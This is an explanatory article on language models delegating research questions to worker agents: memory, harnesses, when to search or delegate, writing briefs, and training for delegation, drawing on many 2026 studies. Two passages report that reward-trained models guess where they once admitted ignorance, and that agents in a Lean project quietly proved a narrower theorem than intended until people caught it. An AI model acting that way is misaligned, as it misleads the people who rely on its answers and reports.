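# Worker agents that answer a running model's questions: delegation, memory and autonomous research loops

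## The running model, its memory and its workers

A worker agent is a language model session that another model, the running model, starts to research one question. The worker searches, reads and calculates in its own workspace, then sends back a report. The running model uses the report to continue the larger task. Coding assistants and research products both work this way. Long tasks repeatedly raise questions that a model cannot answer from memory, and the older options of guessing or stopping to wait for a person are poor.

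In a hypothetical example, a model has maintained an analysis of the world's lithium supply for several weeks. It is partway through arguing that supply will fall short next year when it reaches a point that depends on whether a closed mine has reopened. If the mine is producing again, the shortfall shrinks or disappears. The model's options depend on how it produces text and where its information is stored.

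### Three stores of information

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word; for the Claude models of the AI company Anthropic it comes to about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token:

P(next token | tokens in the context window, weights)

The model's output depends only on its weights and the text in its context window. The weights are the numbers set by training, and the context window is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time. The software around the model uses the output to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A fact can therefore influence the next sentence only if training left a trace of it in the weights or if its text is in the window.

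What a model knows from its weights is called parametric memory. It is broad, and Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that the model picked up these facts as a side effect of learning to predict text. It is also out of date from the day training ends. The weights might hold the mine's location, its owner and the news of its closure, but nothing that has happened since. Further training could in principle add later news, but it won't help a model that needs one fact this afternoon. *Sophia* (Sun, Hong and Zhang, 2025) describes such training as often expensive, usually done in offline batches, and risky for older knowledge unless someone chooses the data carefully.

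The context window is the second store. Anthropic's flagship models can hold up to a million tokens, which Anthropic equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Even a report on lithium could run short of space, because the window also has to hold the standing instructions, every file the model has opened and every page of search results. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about an open-source framework for personal agents, cites evidence that models make poorer use of information in the middle of a long context, however large the window.

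When the window is nearly full, many systems have the model replace the conversation with a summary, a step known as compaction. Zhu and colleagues warn that mistakes in such a summary are silent, that later reasoning builds on them, and that nobody can repair them once the original history is gone. The last point is too strong for some tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, saves every message and tool result to a file on disk, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, so the detail survives. But the model has no cue to look for something its summary left out.

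Such files belong to the third store, external memory, which consists of notes, documents and databases outside the model that survive when its context is cleared. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for instance, lets a model create, read, update and delete files that persist from one session to the next. External memory has no term in the formula above because it affects the model only when something copies a note into the context window. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index, whichever comes first, at the start of each session, so a note can exist and have no effect. In the lithium case, a file from an earlier week lists the mine as closed, while the half-built argument exists only in the context window.

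### The loop and the harness

A model alone turns text into more text and then stops, so it needs a loop to act. The usual pattern is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, which Zhu and colleagues describe as a repeating cycle of thought, action and observation. In the lithium case, the thought might be that the forecast depends on the mine. The action is a search request in a format that software can read. The observation is the text of the results, which is added to the context and used in the next thought. An observation that contradicts what the model expected can therefore change its next step, which isn't possible when a model does all its reasoning before it acts.

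The model writes the search request, and the ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries it out. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a loop in which the harness feeds the model the current state, scans its output for tool calls, executes them and returns the results, until the task counts as complete. People use the word "harness" loosely, so *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) proposes four conditions: a loop, an interface to tools, active management of what enters and leaves the context window, and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. One such control would be a rule that blocks deletion of the lithium notes, whatever the model writes. By this definition, a single model with tools already has a harness, and workers are optional.

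The harness can substantially affect how well a model performs. Zhu and colleagues report that LangChain, a company that makes agent software, raised a model's completion rate on the Terminal Bench 2.0 benchmark from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing only the harness. This is one company's test on one benchmark, so the size of the gain may not carry over to research. It does suggest that claims about what a model can do are often about the model and harness together. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, developers now train frontier models with particular harnesses in the loop, and harnesses tend to become simpler as models take over work that once needed scaffolding. The details of any current product will probably go out of date quickly.

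### What "persistent" means

Describing a model as having worked on lithium for weeks suggests a program that has been running the whole time, and a few projects do aim for that. Sun and colleagues designed Sophia as a layer on top of a language model, meant to generate its own goals and run indefinitely. Their paper is mostly conceptual, as they acknowledge, and the test they emphasise ran for 24 hours in a simulated web environment. Only Sophia's loop is continuous. The underlying model still predicts tokens from a bounded window, and the system relies on a separate memory module to retrieve earlier events.

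The other way to persist is through a series of sessions connected by stored notes. In a blog post quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic's engineers wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." To address this in long programming projects, they had one agent break the specification into a task list. A coding agent then built the features one at a time and, according to Anthropic, left artifacts to carry the context into later sessions.

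Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to mathematics in *Épi*. Their agent carries out complete investigations, called campaigns, that may take many sessions. At the end of each session, the agent records its findings and writes a handover note with the current state and the next steps. The next session receives the relevant records and can open the files they refer to. Long computations keep running between sessions, and the model's weights stay fixed. Over a few days, Épi produced 120 record-setting results, 97 of them geometric packings, so a series of sessions with limited memory can evidently sustain serious work, at least where a program can check each result.

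*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) tested fairly directly how much of an agent's continuity lies in its notes. The researchers left thirteen copies of an agent called Eko on a simulated island for thirty hours each and reset the context every hour, so that only the agent's files carried over. Afterwards, the agents generally did better than newcomers on tasks such as building a tall tower. Performance fell when the researchers deleted the entries about a technique the task needed, and improved when they deleted a false belief that an agent had written down.

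Most present systems seem to be of this second sort, judging by their makers' descriptions and not by any count. The lithium model, for example, works for weeks over many sessions, and between sessions the analysis is a folder of notes and drafts, so the word "running" describes the task.

### What counts as a worker

A worker has its own context window and tools. Anthropic calls its workers subagents, and its *Create custom subagents* describes how they operate in Claude Code. The running model writes a brief that summarises the job. The worker starts with this brief, its own general instructions and, in most cases, the project's standing instruction files. It doesn't receive the running model's conversation or the files that the running model has read. It goes through its own cycles of thought, action and observation, then returns a summary. One variant, the fork, starts with a copy of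 the whole conversation, but its searches and file readings also stay out of the running model's context window.

This is most of the appeal of delegation for the lithium model. A worker might read the owner's quarterly reports, a regulator's notices and the local press. Two hundred pages could pass through the worker's context window while adding only a paragraph to the running model's, which still holds the unfinished argument. The drawback is that an ordinary worker has no information about that argument beyond what the brief contains.

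Retrieval is the simplest of several similar ways to get an answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a query and places them in the context window before the model answers. Anthropic notes that the model need not do the retrieving. A lookup about the mine would return the stored passages that best match the query, perhaps an announcement of a planned restart, but it would not check whether the restart took place. A worker can check, because it can search again based on what it reads.

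An ordinary tool call, such as a web search or a calculation, puts its result straight into the running model's window. Starting a worker is also a tool call, and Anthropic includes it among Claude's tools, but this call starts a model that chooses its own next steps. A background shell command in Claude Code runs without holding up the conversation, but it isn't a worker because it only executes one command, and Anthropic makes clear in its guide to parallel work that no agent is involved. Some search tools use a small model to condense pages, and whether to call that a worker is largely a matter of taste.

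OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two ways to use a specialist agent, which differ in who is responsible for the final answer. In a handoff, the specialist takes over the conversation for its part of the work. If the developer sets up the specialist as a tool instead, a manager agent calls it and stays responsible for the reply. A worker is a specialist used as a tool. If the lithium model had handed its task to a mining specialist, that agent would now be responsible for the report, and its answer would not return to the model's unfinished argument.

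The remaining alternative is to ask a person, and Claude Code has a separate tool for this. People know things that no document contains, such as what the client wants the forecast for. They can also give permission, which a worker cannot do. Anthropic specifies that in Claude Code no message from any agent counts as the user's approval of a pending permission request. Questions of preference and authority therefore belong with a person. A worker can look into questions of public fact, such as whether a mine has reopened, at any hour.

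### From retrieval to background workers

Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation in 2020. Yao and colleagues followed in 2022 with ReAct, which let the model decide during a task when to look something up. In 2025 companies including Anthropic released research products in which a lead model divides a question among several workers that search in parallel. The lead model commonly waited for its workers to finish, but coding tools have since begun to change this. In its release notes for 29 June to 3 July, Anthropic (2026) announced that subagents in Claude Code now run in the background by default, so the main model keeps working and collects their results when they finish. The tool's documentation lists the same default for workers that the main conversation starts. Other companies' tools may behave differently.

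## Recognising a question that memory cannot answer

The lithium model has already written in its draft that the mine is closed, and the sentence reads well. The model will send a worker to check only if something marks the claim as doubtful. A knowledge gap is a question that the task depends on and that the model cannot answer reliably from its weights or context window. Gaps have different causes, which affect whether a worker can help.

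### Four kinds of gap

A model never learned some facts because its training text lacked them or mentioned them too rarely. The size of a small mine's stockpile is probably one of these. Other facts it learned were true when training ended but are now out of date, such as the mine's closure.

A model can also recall a fact when a question is worded one way but not another. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could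 not produce directly, so it may be worth letting a model reason before it calls a worker. However, the study deliberately used facts that don't change, and reasoning cannot tell a model about a change it has no record of, such as the reopening of a mine.

Finally, some questions have no answer because they rest on a false premise or leave out something essential. A worker may well return an answer anyway. According to *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), giving models a search tool raised accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average, but made them 12.8% worse at declining unanswerable ones. A worker also cannot answer a question that only the client can answer.

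The finished text shows none of this. A model learns grammar and tone from billions of sentences but a particular fact from perhaps a handful, so it can write just as fluently when it lacks the fact. The token probabilities carry some information. If the model has only a vague trace of the closure date, they may be spread over several years. But the harness picks one year, and only that year appears in the text. For an outdated fact, the spread may even be narrow, because the training text consistently described the mine as closed.

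Asking a model whether it knows the answer is an unreliable test. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives examples of failure in both directions. One model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous kind of coal, but said it did not know when "Do you know the answer?" came before the same question. In another example, the model said it did not know when asked the question directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew.

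### The decision rule

Suppose a right answer is worth V to the task and a wrong one is worth nothing. Let p_m be the chance that memory is right, p_w the chance that the worker is right, and c the worker's cost. Answering from memory is worth p_m·V on average, and delegating is worth p_w·V − c. The model should therefore delegate when

(p_w − p_m)·V > c

Suppose a correct answer is worth V = $10, asking a worker costs c = $0.50, and the worker is right with probability p_w = 0.9. If the model's memory is right with probability p_m = 0.6, the worker adds 0.3 × $10 = $3.00 of expected value, which exceeds its cost, so the model should delegate. If p_m is 0.88, the worker adds only $0.20, so the model should rely on memory. The model should delegate when p_m is below p_w − c/V, which is 0.85 here.

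This is a simple case of the value of information, an idea from decision theory that *ToolGate* (2026), a paper about agents that handle images, traces to Howard in 1966. If a wrong answer also does damage D, then V + D replaces V in the rule, and a worker becomes worthwhile at a higher p_m. Delegation uses more than the money spent on the worker, but for now a single c covers all of it.

Using a tool can also make an answer worse. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same tasks with a tool forbidden, optional and compulsory. One task was to describe 500 people, places and other entities taken from real chat logs. Where the open model GPT-OSS-120B already did well unaided, compulsory web search made 32% of its answers worse.

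The weak point of the rule is p_m, which the model has to estimate using the same weights that may lack the fact. If p_m is 0.6 but the model estimates 0.9, it skips the worker and gives up $2.50 on average. If p_m is 0.88 but the model estimates 0.6, it calls the worker and wastes $0.30. Overconfidence is the more expensive mistake at these prices, which is some reason to delegate when in doubt.

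A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% chance of being right are right. The rule also requires confidence estimates that separate the questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which questions to hand over.

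GPT-5.5 was poor at recognising which questions needed a search in Wu and colleagues' entity task. It scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it had to search and 0.85 when it could choose. Taking the better of the first two results on each question would have given 0.94, though that figure is somewhat inflated because it picks between noisy scores after the fact. Still, the model searched on 32% of questions and the ideal policy would have searched on 39%, so most of the problem seems to be which questions it chose to search on.

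Further training can also make these estimates less reliable. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained seven open models on additional facts. All seven became more accurate, but in six, the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether it could answer became a worse predictor of whether it was right. In a separate test on mathematics problems, one model's judgement became more certain as it wrote out more of its solution. The test measured certainty but not correctness, so reasoning may partly make a model surer without making it right.

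### An audit of five products

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, October 2026) audits how commercial products make this decision, using 400 multiple-choice questions. Half concern widely known facts, such as which international agreement regulates trade in conventional arms, and the product should answer these at once. The other half concern details from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, such as which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. As far as the researchers know, every model's training had ended before then. Every question includes "not enough information" as an option. Each product answered each question once with its vendor's web search available and once without.

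Two scores, each between −1 and 1, summarise the behaviour. The Net Awareness Score covers the news questions. With search available, a product gains a point for searching and then answering correctly. It loses one for not searching, even if it declines to answer, but a correct answer from memory with a sound reason scores zero. An unsuccessful search also scores zero. The Knowledge Integrity Score covers the familiar questions. A product gains a point for a correct, soundly reasoned answer without a search and loses one for searching or declining to answer. Each score is the total points divided by the number of questions.

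| Product | Searched, news | Searched, familiar | Correct, news | Net Awareness | Knowledge Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 1% | 83% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 1% | 83% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Small | 20% | 0% | 42% | −0.51 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64% | 11% | 26% | −0.15 | 0.42 |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did roughly what the rule recommends, searching on at least 90% of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 familiar ones. Mistral Small, by contrast, did not search on 152 news questions and chose "not enough information" on 90 of those, although it was right 38 times out of 39 when it did search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan suggest that it detected gaps in its knowledge but did not act on them, though they concede that it may just decline often. The second explanation looks weaker because, without the tool, the model declined at most 0.5%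 of the familiar questions.

Much of the good behaviour depended on wording. About 58% of the news questions contained a time word such as "2025" or "recent", compared with only one of the 200 familiar questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98–99% of the news questions with a time word and 77–82% of those without one. Their Net Awareness Scores fell from 0.83–0.85 to 0.57–0.58 when the time word was absent. Mistral Small searched on 34% of the news questions with a time word and 2% of those without one.

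The study has many defects, most of which the researchers report. The fifth product, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is missing from the table because their software recorded a search on every question, whether or not the product searched. The figures for Claude 3.5 Haiku are doubtful because it declined to answer after 79 of its 124 recorded searches, sometimes on the grounds that the date was in the future. The search results probably never reached its final answer. Most products were also told to search only for current or obscure information, but GPT-5 mini was not, so comparing it with Mistral Small is not entirely fair.

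Some answers in the key are wrong, and some questions refer to an article without naming it. Others can be guessed, since products answering news questions without search were right 69–79% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A language model whose judgments had not been validated assessed whether the stated reasons were sound. Without its assessments, the Knowledge Integrity Scores of the first three products in the table rise to 0.97–0.99. The products are also old, with Claude 3.5 Haiku dating from 2024 and the rest from 2025. I would trust the contrast between news and familiar questions, which is too large for these faults to explain, but not the ranking.

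Newer models differ even more in when they search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on the same 1,000 real user prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. On the prompts where each model searched, searching raised GPT-5.3-chat's factuality score from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5, while Claude's fell from 3.41 to 3.29. The harness accounts for some of the variation. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still far more than GPT-5.3-chat's 140. A developer can therefore change how often a model searches with a sentence or two of instructions, but the model's own tendency has more influence.

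### Over-search and under-search

Over-search means searching when memory would do, or continuing to search after finding enough evidence. Under-search means answering when neither memory nor the evidence found so far is good enough. Researchers have mostly studied these errors in models that call a search engine, but a model that starts workers can make the same errors with worse consequences.

*Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that small models search less than large ones despite knowing less. When two specially trained models with 1.7 billion parameters answered from memory only the 5% of queries they were most confident about, their scores fell by 4.8 and 9.0 points, while a 32-billion-parameter model lost 0.3. The researchers recommend that small models always search, so a developer who uses a small running model might reasonably have it delegate by default.

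Training can cause over-search. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that is rewarded. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, searches carry no penalty. In the decision rule, c is then zero, and searching raises the expected reward whenever p_w is even slightly higher than p_m.

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with this kind of reward. By step 50 the agent searched in nearly every attempt, and later about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. With a fixed penalty per search, the agent stopped making searches it needed, and training collapsed around step 250. Part of the difficulty is that p_m changes during training. The share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

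The alternative, SAAS, repeatedly measures which questions the agent can answer without searching. For each question, the agent makes one group of attempts with search disabled and another with search enabled. If at least two attempts without search succeed, SAAS penalizes every search on that question. If none of those succeed but some attempts with search do, it penalizes only searches beyond the smallest number that produced a correct answer. It does not penalize searches in unclear cases or in any attempt that ends in an imperfect answer. The penalties start only after accuracy has stopped improving, so that the agent learns to search before it learns to limit its searches.

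On seven question-answering benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter SAAS model averaged 0.97 searches per question and 48.7% accuracy. HiPRAG, the most accurate rival method, reached 49.8% with 2.19 searches. Giving up that much accuracy is worthwhile if searches are slow or expensive. But the SAAS model still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could have answered from memory. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) supports the diagnosis, reporting that a reward that also accounted for tool use cut unnecessary calls by 60.7% to 66.7% without loss of accuracy.

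The same reward can make a model worse at recognising its limits. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing can only help. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared a model before and after training for correct answers, with instructions to admit when it could not solve a question. Accuracy rose from 41.25% to 51.25%, while the share of "I don't know" replies fell from 18.75% to 3.65%. Precision, the share of attempted answers that were right, rose only slightly, from 50.76% to 53.24%. These numbers are rough because the test set had only 80 questions.

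Rewarding a model simply for saying "I don't know" makes it decline too often, because declining is easier than solving a hard problem. In one version with a fixed reward, a small model declined 53.1% of questions and its accuracy fell to 30.6%. BAPO gives half a point for declining only when none of the model's attempts at that question is correct. It also mostly withholds this reward early in training, and later on questions for which the model is still trying many different answers. Compared with ordinary training of the same 7-billion-parameter model, BAPO lowered average accuracy across four benchmarks from about 51.7% to 50.5% and raised precision from 51.7% to 57.8%. About three quarters of the questions it declined were ones that the ordinarily trained model got wrong. For a running model, an honest "I don't know" is useful mainly as a trigger for delegation, so a small loss of accuracy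 may be worth accepting.

Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, treat both errors as a mismatch between what a model predicts about itself and what it does. At each step of training, a separate query asks the model whether it can answer confidently. The belief score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". Searching with a positive score counts as over-search, and answering with a negative one as under-search. The reward is

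R = correct × (1 + 0.1 × share of steps where score and action agree)

where "correct" is 1 or 0, so a consistent but wrong attempt earns nothing. With a 7-billion-parameter model, MetaRAG reached 45.4% accuracy with 1.74 searches per question, against 43.9% and 1.25 for the strongest rival. It did better partly by searching more, which fits a method that also penalises premature answers.

Qi and colleagues also measured how well a model's uncertainty separated questions it could answer from those it could not, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The untrained model scored 59.5. Three existing training methods lowered the score, in line with the BAPO result, while MetaRAG raised it to 60.2. MetaRAG therefore seems to preserve the model's ability to tell these questions apart more than it improves it.

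All three teams worked mainly with small models and a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. A model's memory in such a test can be incomplete but is rarely out of date, so the results may be of little use for understanding gaps like the mine.

### Self-knowledge or sensitivity to wording

These models have some ability to recognise questions they cannot answer from memory. *Search2Skill* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2026) let four Qwen3 models either answer science questions directly or explore outside sources first. The models chose to explore 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they eventually got wrong than on questions they got right. Exploring could itself have affected this gap, narrowing it when it corrected an answer and widening it when it misled the model, but a gap this large is unlikely to be an accident.

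A model can predict its own mistakes without self-knowledge, because hard questions often look hard to other models too. If it had private information about its own memory, it should predict its mistakes better than another model could. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested this with two large models, each trained to predict its own correctness and the other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction.

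Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, think such tests hide a real but small effect. Their models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's record predicts another's well. They therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Predicting a model's correctness from its own internal activations worked about 5% better than using the other model's activations on factual questions, but no better in mathematics.

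Crude features of wording don't explain everything either. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a classifier that used only word statistics and text lengths scored at most 0.585 at predicting whether answers to trivia questions were right, where 0.5 is chance. But trivia questions offer few clues like "this week", which mattered a lot in the audit. I think models mostly have a general sense of which questions are hard, plus a strong response to time words and a little information about their own memory.

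The decision rule works wherever the estimate comes from, as long as the estimate is accurate. Time words may be absent when the model needs them. The lithium model's question about the mine comes up within its own argument, not in a request for the latest news, and concerns a fact that looks familiar and settled. A crude safeguard is for the harness to require a check on any claim about the present state of the world, however confident the model is.

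Developers with access to a model's internals can also use its activations to predict whether it will answer correctly. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained a simple classifier on activations recorded after a model had processed a question and before it wrote anything. The classifier predicted success better than the model's stated confidence did. Wu and colleagues used a similar estimator to ration searches. With searches allowed on 40% of the entity questions, it raised the scores of five of six open models by 0.02 to 0.05, compared with letting each model use its allowance as questions came up. Their attempts to predict whether a search would help were much less successful, because that also depends on what the tool returns. With a worker, whether asking helps depends partly on how well the running model phrases the question.

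## Handing the question to a worker

To check whether the mine has reopened, the lithium model must send the question to a worker that has no information about the forecast. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this exchange formally and trains a model to handle it well.

### What passes between the two contexts

In a slightly simplified version of their notation, H_t is the running model's history when it takes step t. It contains the original task and every thought, action and observation so far. The model draws its next thought, τ_t, and its next action, a_t, from a probability distribution π that depends on this history:

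τ_t, a_t ~ π( · | H_t )

The sign ~ means "drawn from", the dot stands for any thought and action the model might produce, and the bar means "given". After an ordinary action such as a search, the observation, o_t, joins the history along with the thought and the action. To delegate, the model takes the action

a_t = call(b)

where b is the brief. This starts a separate history for the worker:

H_sub = (b, step 0, step 1, …, step S, r)

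Each step is again a thought, an action and an observation, and r is the report. The worker draws its steps from π( · | b, its own steps so far ), so H_t can influence them only through b. When the worker finishes,

o_t = r

and the running model continues, having received the whole investigation as one observation.

Suppose the lithium analysis raises 20 questions, and each takes 60,000 tokens of reading to answer. If the running model reads everything itself, 20 × 60,000 = 1.2 million tokens enter its context window, more than a million-token window can hold. If workers do the reading and each returns a report of 1,500 tokens, only 20 × 1,500 = 30,000 tokens enter. Twenty briefs of 400 tokens add another 8,000. Delegation doesn't reduce the total amount of reading, because the workers still have to process the 1.2 million tokens.

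The drawback is that the running model never sees what the worker read. Suppose the mine owner's quarterly report announces a restart in March, but a footnote explains that the plant is only processing ore left over from before the closure. A worker asked whether the mine has reopened could answer yes and leave out the footnote. The running model might well have recognised the footnote's importance, because the forecast depends on tonnage, but nothing in H_t indicates that the footnote exists.

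### The brief

Lan and colleagues report that workers given a bare instruction tend to search aimlessly or investigate facts that the running model has already confirmed. They tell their model to write each brief as if for a new collaborator joining the investigation. A useful brief contains the question, the reason for asking it, what the running model has established and ruled out, the form the answer should take, and the limits of the work.

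A bad brief for the mine, here given the invented name Harrow, would be:

> Research the current status of the Harrow lithium mine and report back.

"Status" could refer to the mine's ownership, its permits or its output. The worker might return a history of the site, or a rumour that the running model had already dismissed. A better brief would be:

> Has the Harrow lithium mine resumed production? If so, since when, and at what annual rate? I am forecasting next year's lithium supply and currently expect a shortfall of 40,000 tonnes. Harrow produced 50,000 tonnes a year before it closed, so the rate matters as much as the date. We know that the owner suspended mining 14 months ago because prices were low. A trade newsletter reported in spring that a restart was planned, but this is unconfirmed. It named no source, so please don't rely on it or on articles that repeat it. I have already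 read the last annual report, which is too old to help. Start with the owner's quarterly reports and the regulator's notices. An announced restart is not enough. Processing ore left over from before the closure doesn't count as a restart either, but tell me if you find it. Answer in under 300 words. Give the date and web address of the source for each claim, and include any evidence against your answer. If you can't settle the question after about 30 pages, stop and tell me what is missing.

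This takes the running model perhaps 400 tokens and gives the worker the reason the answer matters. It doesn't include a particular answer to confirm, because that might bias the worker toward that answer.

A brief can include more than the question and its background. Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026), in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, used a team of agents to translate a theorem from quantum physics into Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. Each worker had access only to the instructions, notes and files that came with its task. The notes could include a list of statements known to be false, with counterexamples, or a memo from an earlier agent that had searched for useful existing results.

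Their project also shows how agents can answer a narrower question than people meant to ask. Early on, the agents proved the theorem under an additional assumption, which made it easier to prove but restricted it to a much smaller class of cases. Lean accepted the proof because it was correct. Human review eventually led to a correction, but by then many later arguments depended on the assumption, and the agents had to reorganise them. A worker would make a similar mistake if it returned a well-sourced report that Harrow's owner has announced a restart. This is why the better brief names some similar answers that would not be enough.

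A brief with little context can still work if the question is narrow. In an example from Lan and colleagues, the task is to identify an Australian motorway from seven clues. Three workers independently suggested the Coomera Connector in Queensland. The running model then found that one consortium was building the motorway and another had built a railway mentioned in the clues, although a company called Fulton Hogan belonged to both. In its next brief, it asked a worker whether Fulton Hogan led each consortium and suggested five searches. Despite the harness's instructions, it didn't mention the puzzle or explain why leadership mattered, but the worker still returned a detailed report that Fulton Hogan led both.

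### Training a model to delegate

Lan and colleagues use the term "delegation intelligence" for the ability to split up a task, decide what to hand over and use the results. Their harness gives the running model tools for searching the web, reading pages, finding academic papers, running Python code and starting workers. Workers have the same tools except the last, so they cannot start workers of their own.

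The harness's written instructions tell the running model to delegate any search that takes several steps and to do only quick lookups itself. It must write full briefs and decide for itself which hypothesis to pursue, when to stop and which of two conflicting reports to believe. Workers must cite a source for every important claim. Most of these rules are only prompt instructions, so a model can fail to follow them, as happened with the motorway brief.

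The main test was BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions about hard-to-find information on the web. According to LLM Stats' *BrowseComp Long Context 128k*, the questions require persistence and creative searching, but their answers are short and easy to verify. A model may have to follow several vague clues to one person or place, as in the motorway puzzle.

On 200 of these questions, the open model DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7% in an existing harness without workers. Adding the worker tool with only a description of its parameters raised the score to 50.0%, and the full harness raised it to 57.7%. The 2.3-point gain from the tool alone could be chance. The 10-point gain is more convincing, but the experiment changed all the instructions at once. The model also started workers much more often under the full harness, so the improvement may come from more delegation, better briefs, the citations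 or some combination.

Instructions did not have the same effect on a smaller model, Tongyi DeepResearch, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. It never called a worker, although the harness's instructions strongly recommended it. Lan and colleagues therefore trained it on examples, which they made by running the harness on questions from two public datasets and recording every thought, tool call and result. In some runs, the same model served as both delegator and worker. In others, a stronger model delegated to a weaker one, and the researchers kept only the stronger model's part of the recording. They expected unreliable workers to make the stronger model divide tasks more deliberately and check results more carefully.

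They then discarded runs with wrong final answers and examples with repeated identical calls, invented citations or misused tools. They trained the model to predict its own thoughts and actions in the remaining examples, but not the text the tools returned. The resulting model, SearchSwarm, scored 68.1% on BrowseComp, compared with 43.4% for the original.

About a third of this gain appears without any workers, although this estimate is rough because the question sets differ. With the worker tool switched off, SearchSwarm scored 52.0% on the 200-question subset and the original model scored 43.5%. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model also learned to break problems down and keep track of its progress.

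After training, the running model delegated heavily, with calls to workers making up over 70% of its tool calls on BrowseComp. When it used other tools, it often opened pages that workers had cited. On GAIA, a benchmark of varied tasks for AI assistants, opening pages accounted for 26.4% of its calls and new searches for 11.1%. Opening cited pages partly makes up for not seeing everything the worker read, because the running model can inspect the few pages its argument depends on. But it can only inspect pages that the report cites, so it would still miss a relevant page that the worker left out.

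Citations don't prevent mistakes either. The final explanation in the motorway example has the right answer, but it gives August 2025 as the date the name "Coomera Connector" became public, even though it quotes a parliamentary answer from 2021 that uses the name.

SearchSwarm's score is good for a small model but far below the current best. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2% on BrowseComp as of July 2026. It also lists single-agent scores of 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for Sol. The 92.2% probably comes from a multi-agent version of Sol, since LLM Reference records 90.4% as Sol's standard single-agent score and lists the multi-agent result separately. In its own tests in August, OpenRouter measured 89.0% for its best combination, Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search service.

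Strong models seem to gain only a few points on BrowseComp from working in groups. An earlier leaderboard, Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% with several. For Sol the difference is 1.8 points, if the higher figure is a multi-agent result. Scores above 90% leave little room to measure a benefit on this benchmark.

Workers can make an untrained small model worse. *HERMES* (Li, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) studies "contextual reasoning", which means deciding how to use fresh contexts and what information to carry into them. A model might use a fresh context to retry the whole problem, solve part of it or check a solution. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on competition mathematics with only 8,000 tokens per context. It solved 37.1% of the problems alone and 16.2% when it could launch up to six workers. Claude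 Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did at least as well with workers as without.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on successful examples from those two models and then with reinforcement learning. Its score with workers rose to 47.3%, while its score without them stayed about the same, at 36.4%, so it had evidently learned to use workers rather than to do better mathematics. Extra context alone doesn't explain the gain, because the untrained model scored 41.8% with a single context as large as all seven small ones together. The benefit may not extend far beyond mathematics, since on a science benchmark the trained model scored 24.1% with workers, compared with 23.6% for the untrained model alone.

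### Whether the asker or the searcher matters more

A developer with one powerful model and one small one has to choose which should ask the questions and which should search. In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) tested this choice on 3,869 questions, most of which require several linked facts. A delegating model split each question into parts, and workers looked up the parts in a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Another model, always Qwen3-32B, wrote the final answer from the workers' reports, so differences in writing ability did not affect the comparison.

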